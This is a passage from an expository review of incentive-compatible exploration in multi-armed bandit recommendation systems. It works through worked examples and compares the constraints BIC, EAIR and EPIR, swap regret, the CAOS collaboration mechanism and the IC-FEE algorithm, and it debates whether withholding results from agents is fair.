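But half the agents have seen nothing and might still be willing to try arm 2. The planner cannot recommend it because each recommendation must suit everyone who might receive it.

### Letting people choose any reasonable arm

Chakarov and colleagues replace that requirement with the weaker assumption that agents avoid dominated arms. An arm is dominated if another arm is at least as good in expectation in every situation the agent considers possible, and better in at least one. These situations can differ in the prior and in how earlier agents behaved. An agent may choose any undominated arm, and the planner may send any message, such as a number or the name of an arm. The planner has to learn enough whichever undominated arms the agents choose.

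To fix the two-arm example, the planner still uses the names of arms as messages. It follows the original scheme with a cut-off of 0.799, but if an agent ignores a message, the planner repeats it to the next agent. Since half the agents are uninformed, the planner needs two attempts on average to find one.

The uninformed agents must still want to follow the message, even though they know the planner may be repeating it. Agent 3 may hear "arm 2" for any of the four reasons below, which use a cut-off rounded to 0.8.

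| Situation | Probability | Arm 2's expected advantage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 paid less than 0.4, and arm 2 paid 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Arm 1 paid 0.4 to 0.8, and agent 2 found that arm 2 paid 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Arm 1 paid 0.4 to 0.8, and agent 2 was informed and refused | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| Arm 1 paid more than 0.8, and the planner wants agent 3 to explore | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

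The total is 0.02, so she follows the message. (The paper's proof claims that the recommended arm is the better choice at every stage of the scheme. The third row is an exception, because the planner repeats the message only if arm 1 paid more than 0.4. The scheme works because the total over all the situations is still positive.)

If more than about 64% of agents were informed, the total would be negative and agent 3 would refuse. The planner could then wait until a later agent to handle the cases where arm 1 paid more than 0.8. By then, the planner is more likely to know what arm 2 pays.

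Messages other than the name of an arm can help with ties. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm 2's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The first agent could reasonably take either arm. If she takes arm 2, the planner tells agent 2 the reward she received. If she takes arm 1, the planner sends agent 2 a random number between 0.5 and 1.

If agent 2 receives a number above 0.5, it may be arm 2's real reward, which would make arm 2 better, or a random number, which would leave the two arms equally good in expectation. Arm 1 is dominated, so agent 2 takes arm 2. She knows the policy, so the planner hasn't deceived her, but the scheme relies on her acting on the mere possibility that the first agent took arm 2.

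### When does this freedom prevent learning?

No message helps if everyone sees the full history, since that is the same as publishing everything.

Letting people choose freely can also stop learning when they have no outside information but are unsure which prior is right. Chakarov and colleagues give an example with three arms and two possible priors.

| | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
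| Arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arm 3 | 0.25 or 0.55, equally likely | 0.25 or 0.55, equally likely |

If agents follow any undominated recommendation, the planner starts with arm 3. If that arm yields 0.25, the planner recommends arm 1 to the next agent and learns from her reward which prior is right. But if agents choose for themselves, they may all take arm 3, because it yields at least 0.25 and either of the others might yield nothing. Half the time, everyone then gets 0.25 forever, even though another arm would have yielded 0.5.

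Learning can fail even when everyone shares one prior, if people won't switch arms for a small improvement. Suppose an agent may choose any arm unless she knows that another is better by more than 0.04. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and arm 2 gives 0.48 or 0.51 with equal probability, so their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.495.

Agents who care about every small difference start with arm 1, and the planner can reveal its reward. If the reward is 0, the next agent tries arm 2. But agents who ignore small differences may all choose arm 2, whatever the planner tells them, because arm 1's expected advantage is at most 0.02 until someone tries it. Half the time, arm 1 would have given a reward of 1, and everyone misses out on about 0.5 per round.

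If agents instead follow any recommendation within 0.04 of the best arm, exploration is easier because the planner can recommend arm 1 first and arm 2 second.

These worst-case theorems show that people could behave reasonably and still prevent learning, but they don't show that this is likely. The positive results cover only particular examples with static rewards. Chakarov and colleagues leave open which kinds of outside information allow exploration in general, and what happens when rewards are noisy.

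### Does it help if people don't know their place in the queue?

In the earlier example, the old drug cures 60% of patients and the new one cures either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. No BIC policy can recommend the new drug to patients who know their place in the queue.

Now suppose there are 1,000 patients, and each thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. The planner gives the new drug to the first 100 and the better drug to everyone else. A patient has a 10% chance of being one of the first 100, which contributes an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. She also has a 45% chance of coming later and hearing "new drug" because it works, which contributes an expected gain of 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. The gain exceeds the loss, so she follows the advice when she hears "new drug".

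Kremer and colleagues noticed this effect for two arms with static rewards. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) extends it to people with conflicting priors that the planner does not know. The argument depends on swap regret, a stricter measure of performance.

Ordinary regret compares the planner's choices with always using the same arm. Swap regret measures how much the planner could have gained by replacing each arm, whenever it recommended that arm, with some other arm. Suppose the planner recommends road A for 50 days and road C for the next 50, and the rewards are as follows.

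| Days | Recommended road | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 51 to 100 | C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The recommended roads average 0.7, while the best single road, B, averages 0.5, so ordinary regret is negative. But drivers who heard "road A" would have gained 0.2 by taking road B. Road A is recommended on half the days, so replacing A with B and leaving C alone gives a swap regret of 0.1 per day.

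In general, let I_t be the arm that the planner recommends in round t, u_t(i) the reward of arm i in that round, and φ a rule that replaces each arm with another or leaves it unchanged. Average swap regret is the highest value, over all such rules, of

(1/T) · Σ [u_t(φ(I_t)) − u_t(I_t)],

where the sum runs over all T rounds.

### Why does low swap regret make people follow advice?

Consider an agent who thinks she is equally likely to arrive in any round and that everyone else follows the advice. Let r be the algorithm's average swap regret. Leaving out some smaller error terms, the argument is as follows:

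1. Before she hears anything, she considers the plan "if I hear arm a, I will take arm b". Because she could be in any round, her expected gain from this plan is the average gain from replacing a with b, which is at most r.
2. She gains only if she actually hears "arm a". Once she has heard it, her expected gain is therefore at most r divided by the probability of hearing it.
3. This probability can't be tiny if she thinks that arm a might well be the best. Suppose she gives at least probability α to its being better than every other arm by at least Δ. In that case, every round with a different recommendation adds at least Δ to the total regret, so a share of at most r/Δ of the rounds can have one. The probability of hearing "arm a" is therefore at least α · (1 − r/Δ).
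4. Her expected gain from taking another arm is thus at most r / (α · (1 − r/Δ)).

For example, if α = 0.2, Δ = 0.1 and r = 0.001, she can gain at most about 0.005 by ignoring the advice.

The planner doesn't need to know anyone's prior. Ramalingam and colleagues use algorithms with low regret for every possible sequence of rewards, so agents expect low regret whatever they believe about the arms. A driver's prior can therefore include a traffic report, as long as she still thinks each road might be the best.

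### What does the argument still require?

Agents must be unsure of their place in the queue. They needn't think every place is equally likely, but if they don't, each round's contribution to swap regret must be weighted by the probability the agent assigns to being in it. The planner can handle many such beliefs at once by using an algorithm with low regret on every long stretch of consecutive rounds. The paper uses Exp4.S, which works for any agent whose belief is uniform over a long enough stretch, or a mixture of such beliefs.

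"Long enough" means well above √T, which is 1,000 rounds for a million agents, and the actual bound requires even more. For example, if two arms have fixed average rewards, α = 0.2, Δ = 0.1, and the unspecified constant in the regret bound is assumed to be 1, an agent who could be anywhere among a million can gain at most about 0.05 by disobeying. If she can narrow her place down to a stretch of 100,000 rounds, the limit rises to about 0.9, which is almost useless because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The planner can tune the algorithm to shorter stretches, but may then lose the guarantee of low regret over the whole run.

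Agents must also believe that average rewards change slowly, by somewhat less than 0.001 per round for a million agents. This assumption lets the planner use ordinary regret instead of swap regret, which is harder to keep low. The actual rewards can change in any way, since the result concerns only what agents believe when they decide.

Each agent must think that every arm has some chance of being the best by a clear margin. (The paper describes the usual condition, that no arm dominates another, as weaker than this one. For independent arms, it is actually stronger. The 60% drug satisfies the new condition, since either drug may be better by at least 20 percentage points, but it violates the usual one.)

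The result is an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium, so nobody can gain more than a small amount by ignoring the advice if everyone else follows it. If many people ignore it, the algorithm may no longer have low regret, and the others would then lose their reason to comply. People must also be willing to forgo the small gain. The drivers described by Chakarov and colleagues, who don't switch roads to save a minute, meet this condition only if the road they stay on is the recommended one rather than their usual one.

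### Can the planner simply show people data?

Immorlica and colleagues assume less about how people reason. Their planner shows each agent the results of some earlier agents, picked in advance. If she sees another agent's choice, she must also see everything that agent saw. Otherwise, she might wonder whether someone chose arm 2 because of a bad result from arm 1 that the planner has hidden. This condition lets her take the data at face value without working out what the planner is trying to achieve.

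People also don't have to calculate exactly. The model assumes that each person's estimate of an arm lies within a confidence interval around its observed average. Some people can be optimistic and others pessimistic, and the planner doesn't need to know who is which.

In the simplest policy, members of each focus group see only their own group's earlier results, and exploration comes from chance differences between groups. Suppose every group starts with arm 1, which cures half its patients, and tries arm 2 if its first three patients all fail to recover. Each group then has a one in eight chance of trying arm 2. With 100 groups, about 12 should try it on average, and the chance that none does is less than one in 500,000. The planner shows the combined results to everyone who comes later.

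This policy is wasteful because the amount of exploration doesn't depend on how close the arms are. Its regret grows about as fast as that of a planner that tries each arm a fixed number of times and then commits to one. Immorlica and colleagues improve on this for two arms by adding agents who each see the results of several focus groups. These agents all choose the better arm when it is clearly better, but when the arms are close, chance leads some of them to explore further. With more levels of this kind, the policy matches the best possible regret rate for a fixed number of arms, up to logarithmic factors, and each agent still sees a substantial share of the history.

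The planner still has to keep some results from some people, since the groups would otherwise all copy one another. The method works if a little information leaks between groups, but it would fail if everyone saw every result.

### What if the same people keep coming back?

All these methods assume that each agent makes one choice and leaves. A hospital that treats patients every week collects its own data and can plan ahead, so the planner may no longer know more than the hospital does. But such an agent will want other people's results in future, and the threat of losing access to them can give it a reason to explore.

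Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, use this threat in a mechanism called CAOS. Several agents face the same arms, and each chooses one in every round. At the start of a round, each member of the group compares the reward she can expect from staying with what she could get by learning alone. If staying is no better, she leaves for good. The remaining members then do the following:

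1. They use the arms that a shared bandit algorithm assigns to them.
2. They show one another which arms they used.
3. They share their rewards only with members who used the assigned arm.
4. They pass on all the rewards they have received, so that everyone in the group has the same information.

If members shared rewards before showing their choices, one of them could use the arm that looked best, collect the results of everyone else's exploration and then leave. Because they show their choices first, the others can exclude her before she learns anything from that round.

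Barnea and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by breaking the rules if everyone else follows them. If the shared algorithm is Thompson sampling and assigns the same arm to all m members, each member's regret is of order √(K · T/m) + K, up to logarithmic factors. Over a long horizon, each member of a group of 100 therefore has about a tenth of the regret they would have alone.

An algorithm that divides exploration unequally can break up the group. Suppose learning alone gives a regret of R. In a group of 100, the algorithm picks one member at random to bear a regret of 2R, while each of the others bears only 2R/99. Before the draw, everyone expects a regret of 0.04R and is happy to join. After the draw, the chosen member does better by leaving. The algorithm then picks another member, who leaves too, and so on until everyone is learning alone.

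CAOS assumes that the members share a prior and can verify one another's choices and rewards. Members can withhold results but can't invent them. CAOS also gives the hospital, but not its patients, a reason to explore. The patients may be different people in each round.

### Has anyone tested these ideas on real people?

None of these four papers reports a test on real people. Chakarov, Ramalingam, Barnea and their colleagues give only mathematical results. Immorlica and colleagues add a small simulation of their focus groups, in which the agents behave as the model assumes.

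They also cite experiments by other researchers in which similar simple rules predicted behaviour well in some situations where people learn from one another. These experiments support their assumption about how people use data, but not their disclosure policies as a whole. We can't tell from them whether a patient would follow a recommendation that comes with no data, or whether she would recognise that a small chance of being an explorer is worth accepting.

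## Is advice that people want to follow also safe for them?

A planner can give advice that every agent is willing to follow and still send some of them to arms it expects to be worse than the ones they would have chosen alone. Agents may also refuse advice that is safe in every round. Both constraints set a minimum expected reward, but safety is judged using the planner's information and incentive compatibility using the agent's.

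### Whose expectation has to be high enough?

BIC uses only what the agent knows (the prior, the announced policy, her place in line and the recommendation), whereas EAIR and invariable safety use everything the planner knows, including every earlier result.

BIC compares the recommended arm with every other arm, while EAIR compares the portfolio only with the default. The planner checks EAIR before drawing an arm, whereas the agent decides whether to follow the advice after the draw.

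A planner can satisfy both constraints by acting as a delegate, which always recommends the arm that looks best given the planner's information. The agent knows less than the planner, but the recommended arm is the best choice in every situation that could have led to the recommendation, so it is also her best choice on average. However, a delegate explores very little.

### How does the three-agent scheme look to the planner?

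In Chakarov and colleagues' two-arm example, arm 1's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and arm 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The BIC scheme has agent 2 try arm 2 if arm 1's reward was at most 0.8, and has agent 3 try it otherwise. By then, the planner knows arm 1's exact reward.

| Arm 1's reward | Probability | Who tries arm 2 | Average change in her expected reward, as the planner sees it | Does EAIR allow it? |
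|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | 0.4 | Agent 2 | +0.2 | Yes |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | Agent 2 | −0.2 | No |
| Above 0.8 | 0.2 | Agent 3 | −0.5 | No |

When agent 2 hears "arm 2", she can't tell the first two rows apart. They are equally likely, so she expects to lose nothing by following the advice. But the planner knows which row applies. If arm 1 gave a reward of 0.7, the planner expects her to get 0.3 less from arm 2 than if she had ignored the advice.

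EAIR rules out the last two rows because any weight on arm 2 would then bring the portfolio's expected reward below arm 1's.

The long-run average reward under EAIR follows from the two cases. With probability 0.4, arm 1 paid at most 0.4, and 0.2 on average. The planner then tries arm 2 and keeps the better arm, which yields 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. With probability 0.6, everyone stays with arm 1, which yields 0.7 on average. The total is

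0.4 × 0.52 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.628.

The BIC scheme yields 0.7 and no learning yields 0.5, so EAIR keeps 64% of the possible gain from learning.

Agents also get 0.628 if the planner publishes all the results. This is because, with any two arms and apart from ties, EAIR allows the planner to try arm 2 only when a greedy agent who had seen every result would choose it herself. Portfolios help only when there are at least three arms, because with two the planner can balance arm 2 only with the default.

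The extra learning under BIC requires one agent to try an arm that the planner expects to be worse than the default. This happens to either agent 2 or agent 3 in 60% of runs. Averaged over all runs, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Each agent from the fourth on gains 0.072 on average compared with EAIR, so the total benefit grows with the number of agents while the loss stays at 0.18.

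### A fair offer or a betrayal of trust?

Mansour and colleagues call BIC a fairness guarantee, because taking part cannot lower an agent's expected reward. In the example, agent 2 expects 0.5 whether or not she uses the service.

This argument holds whatever the planner's motives. Mansour and colleagues extend their method to planners with interests of their own, such as a vendor who would rather sell expensive products. Even then, each customer expects to do at least as well with the vendor's advice as without it.

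In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar and colleagues reply that such algorithms treat agents unfairly, because those who explore receive lower expected rewards and some would be better off with their default arm. They think people would naturally see this as a "betrayal of trust". *Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors* (2025) repeats the objection. In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, Bahar and colleagues describe the use of hidden results as manipulation. However, they also list BIC among the safety requirements that their constraint could strengthen.

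The two sides could agree on every number in the table and still disagree, because they start from different premises. Mansour and colleagues' position depends on measuring a person's loss by what she could have expected given her own information, in which case the first two rows cancel out. Bahar and colleagues' position depends on holding an adviser responsible for what it knows. The rows then don't cancel out, because the planner already knows which one applies when it gives its advice. If arm 1 paid 0.7, the planner sent agent 2 to an arm worth 0.4 on average, knowing that she would have received 0.7 if she had never opened the app.

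The planner could ask for consent before the first round, but whether that settles the matter depends on what people would get if they refused.

| Agent | Acting alone | EAIR planner | BIC scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| 4 and later | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.7 |

If the alternative is to act alone, agent 2 has no reason to refuse the BIC scheme, and everyone after her has a good reason to accept it. Agents 2 and 3 would refuse it if they could instead use a planner that respects EAIR. But if there are 1,000 agents and none knows her place in line, each expects a reward of about 0.70 from the BIC scheme and 0.63 from the EAIR planner, so they would all choose the BIC scheme.

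Consent is a good answer to the charge of deception. Someone who understood the policy and agreed to it can't complain that the planner kept results from her, since she agreed to that too. But if the planner has a duty to act on what it knows, as a doctor or financial adviser may have, the patient or client may not be able to waive that duty. BIC also doesn't require the planner to ask for consent. It requires only that a rational person would follow the advice, and most drivers who open a navigation app have never considered its exploration policy.

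EAIR is open to a milder form of the same complaint. In the three-arm example from *Fiduciary Bandits*, the prior averages are 15, 10 and 5. If the default arm turns out to be worth 8, the planner can use a lottery that gives the third arm with probability 0.4. When the lottery selects that arm, the planner recommends it despite knowing that the default would pay the agent 3 more on average. Under EAIR, however, the agent could have accepted the lottery instead of the default even if she had seen everything the planner had seen, whereas nobody who had seen arm 1 pay 0.7 in the earlier example would have accepted arm 2. Only a planner that satisfies EPIR avoids the complaint completely.

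### Can safe advice be unconvincing?

The three-agent scheme satisfies BIC but not EAIR, while the reverse is true of the lottery in the three-arm example. Suppose the lottery's second agent is told to take the third arm. She knows that only the default arm has been tried, so she still expects 10 from the second arm and 5 from the third. She would therefore rather take the second arm, whatever reward the default arm gave. She has no reason to follow the recommendation, even though the portfolio it came from is safe.

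A stricter safety requirement doesn't solve this problem. If the default is worth 3, a planner under EPIR may try the third arm before the second, since both look better than the default. The second agent would again refuse the recommendation.

This conflict cannot arise with two arms, because any planner that satisfies EAIR also satisfies BIC. The planner recommends arm 2 only when it expects arm 2 to be at least as good as the default, arm 1, so an agent who hears "arm 2" can expect the same. If she hears "arm 1", she can rule out some of the cases in which arm 2 looked better. Arm 1 already had the higher prior mean, and ruling out those cases can only increase its expected advantage.

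### How can a planner satisfy both constraints?

Bahar and colleagues combine the two constraints in an algorithm called IC-FEE, short for Incentive Compatible Fiduciary Explore & Exploit. It uses FEE to decide what to explore and hides each exploring agent in a group, as Mansour and colleagues do. With K arms, it works as follows:

1. Give the default arm to the first agent.
2. If the default's reward is below the lowest prior average, give agents 2 to K whichever arm looks best at the time. Otherwise, give them the default arm too.
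3. Divide the remaining agents into phases of B. While FEE is still exploring, pick one agent at random in each phase and give her FEE's next recommendation.
4. Give the other agents in the phase the best-looking arm if the planner has found an arm better than the default. If it hasn't, give them the default.
5. Once FEE has finished exploring, give everyone the arm that it has settled on.

Every recommendation satisfies EAIR because the default does so trivially, the best-looking arm is at least as good as the default, and FEE's portfolios are designed to satisfy it.

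The method of Mansour and colleagues gives everyone except the explorer the arm that looks best. IC-FEE can't always do this, because it may need that arm for a portfolio. Suppose again that the default is worth 8. The second arm looks best, so under the usual method the other agents would try it immediately. There is a 9/21 (43%) chance that it would turn out to be worth 8 or less, leaving the planner with no arm to balance the third. If the other agents take the default instead, the first explorer has a 40% chance of drawing the third arm while the second is still untried. This reduces the chance that the planner is left without such an arm to 0.6 × 43%, or about 26%.

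The early agents in step 2 give later agents a reason to think an unpromising arm may be good. In the three-arm example, the default is worth less than 5 with probability 5/31. All the other arms then look better, so the planner doesn't need to save any of them. If the second arm also disappoints, agent 3 tries the third arm, which may turn out to be the best. A later agent who is recommended arm 3 can't tell whether this happened or whether she is the explorer.

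### How long must the phases be?

The proof uses two numbers that depend on the prior. For each arm, there must be a probability of at least γ that every other arm's reward is below this arm's prior average by at least ξ. If H is the highest possible reward, IC-FEE uses phases of length

B = H / (ξ · γ) + 1,

with the fraction rounded up to a whole number.

In the three-arm example, H is 30 and the third arm is the hardest to recommend. Its prior average is 5, so with ξ = 2 we need the probability that the other two arms are both worth 3 or less. That probability is 4/31 × 4/21, or about 2.5%, and the formula gives B = 612.

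An agent who hears "arm 3" has a 1 in 612 chance of being the explorer, and she would lose at most 30 by exploring, so her expected loss is at most 30/612 = 0.049. In the 2.5% of cases where both other arms are poor, arm 3 is better than either by at least 2 on average. This gives her an expected gain of about 2 × 0.0246 = 0.049, which is just enough to offset the largest possible expected loss.

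This is very cautious, since the loss from exploring is rarely close to 30. In the first phase, the actual gain over taking the second arm is 0.124 from cases where the third arm has already proved best, and the loss from being the explorer is at most 0.56/B. Five people per phase would therefore be enough at that point.

The algorithm also needs the usual condition on the prior that every arm might turn out to be worth less than the prior average of any lower-ranked arm. If this fails for some pair, Bahar and colleagues remove the lower-ranked arm from the problem. A safe arm with a known value is therefore a problem for IC-FEE whenever it is the default, because its value can't turn out lower than expected.

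### What does it cost to add incentives to safety?

With n agents, IC-FEE's average reward falls short of the best that any EAIR planner can achieve by at most an amount of order

K · H³ / (n · ξ · γ).

This bound is FEE's bound multiplied by roughly the phase length, because each of FEE's recommendations now takes a whole phase. The shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. If the condition on the prior holds, a planner that already respects EAIR can therefore make its advice incentive-compatible without further loss in the long run.

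The wait can be long, though. In the three-arm example, FEE needs at most 93 exploratory recommendations on average. With phases of 612 people, that takes about 57,000 people. If each of them lost the maximum of 30, the total loss would be about 1.7 million, or 0.017 per person when averaged over 100 million people. If phases of five were enough throughout, the average loss would be 0.014 per person over only one million people.

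Bahar and colleagues also give a version for EPIR with the same phase length. It is simpler because EPIR never uses a good arm to balance a bad one. This version therefore does not need to save good arms and can give everyone except the explorer the arm that looks best.

IC-FEE still has to compute FEE's exploration plan, which takes about twice as long with each additional arm. *Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors* presents a mechanism that its authors believe is the first to run efficiently while satisfying both individual rationality and incentive compatibility for non-trivial reward distributions. The mechanism relies on a stochastic order among the arms.

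### Why is FEE enough if people don't know their place in line?

IC-FEE hides explorers because agents know when they arrive. If every place in line is equally likely, Bahar and colleagues prove that the original FEE is already incentive-compatible, as long as there are enough agents. (Ramalingam and colleagues use the same kind of uncertainty when rewards change over time.)

The argument depends on how often agents hear "arm 3" when that arm is the best and when it isn't. If FEE tries the third arm and it turns out to be the best, nearly everyone is told "arm 3" from then on. If it isn't the best, only a few people are told "arm 3", either in the first trial or while FEE uses it to explore other arms. Someone who hears "arm 3" is therefore much more likely to be in a run where the third arm is the best. Because rewards are whole numbers, the third arm is then better than the others by at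 least 1, while a mistake loses at most H.

Let δ be the smallest probability that any given arm is strictly better than all the others. The theorem applies if

n ≥ (24 · H² / δ) · max{K, H · log(4H/δ)}.

In the three-arm example, δ is about 0.054 and the formula requires about 93 million agents, again far more than necessary. Agents might resist only a recommendation of the third arm. FEE tries this arm in at most 10/31 of cases, and doing so loses at most 5 on average compared with the second arm, so the expected loss over the whole run is at most about 1.6. From the fourth round on, the cases where the third arm has proved best add at least 0.124 per round, so twenty agents are enough.

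When people don't know their place in the order, they are just as willing to follow a planner that guarantees them nothing. Bahar and colleagues show that, under the same condition on the prior and with every place equally likely, trying each arm once and then using the best is also incentive-compatible. In the three-arm example, the third agent would get an arm with an average reward of 5 even if the default arm had yielded 30.
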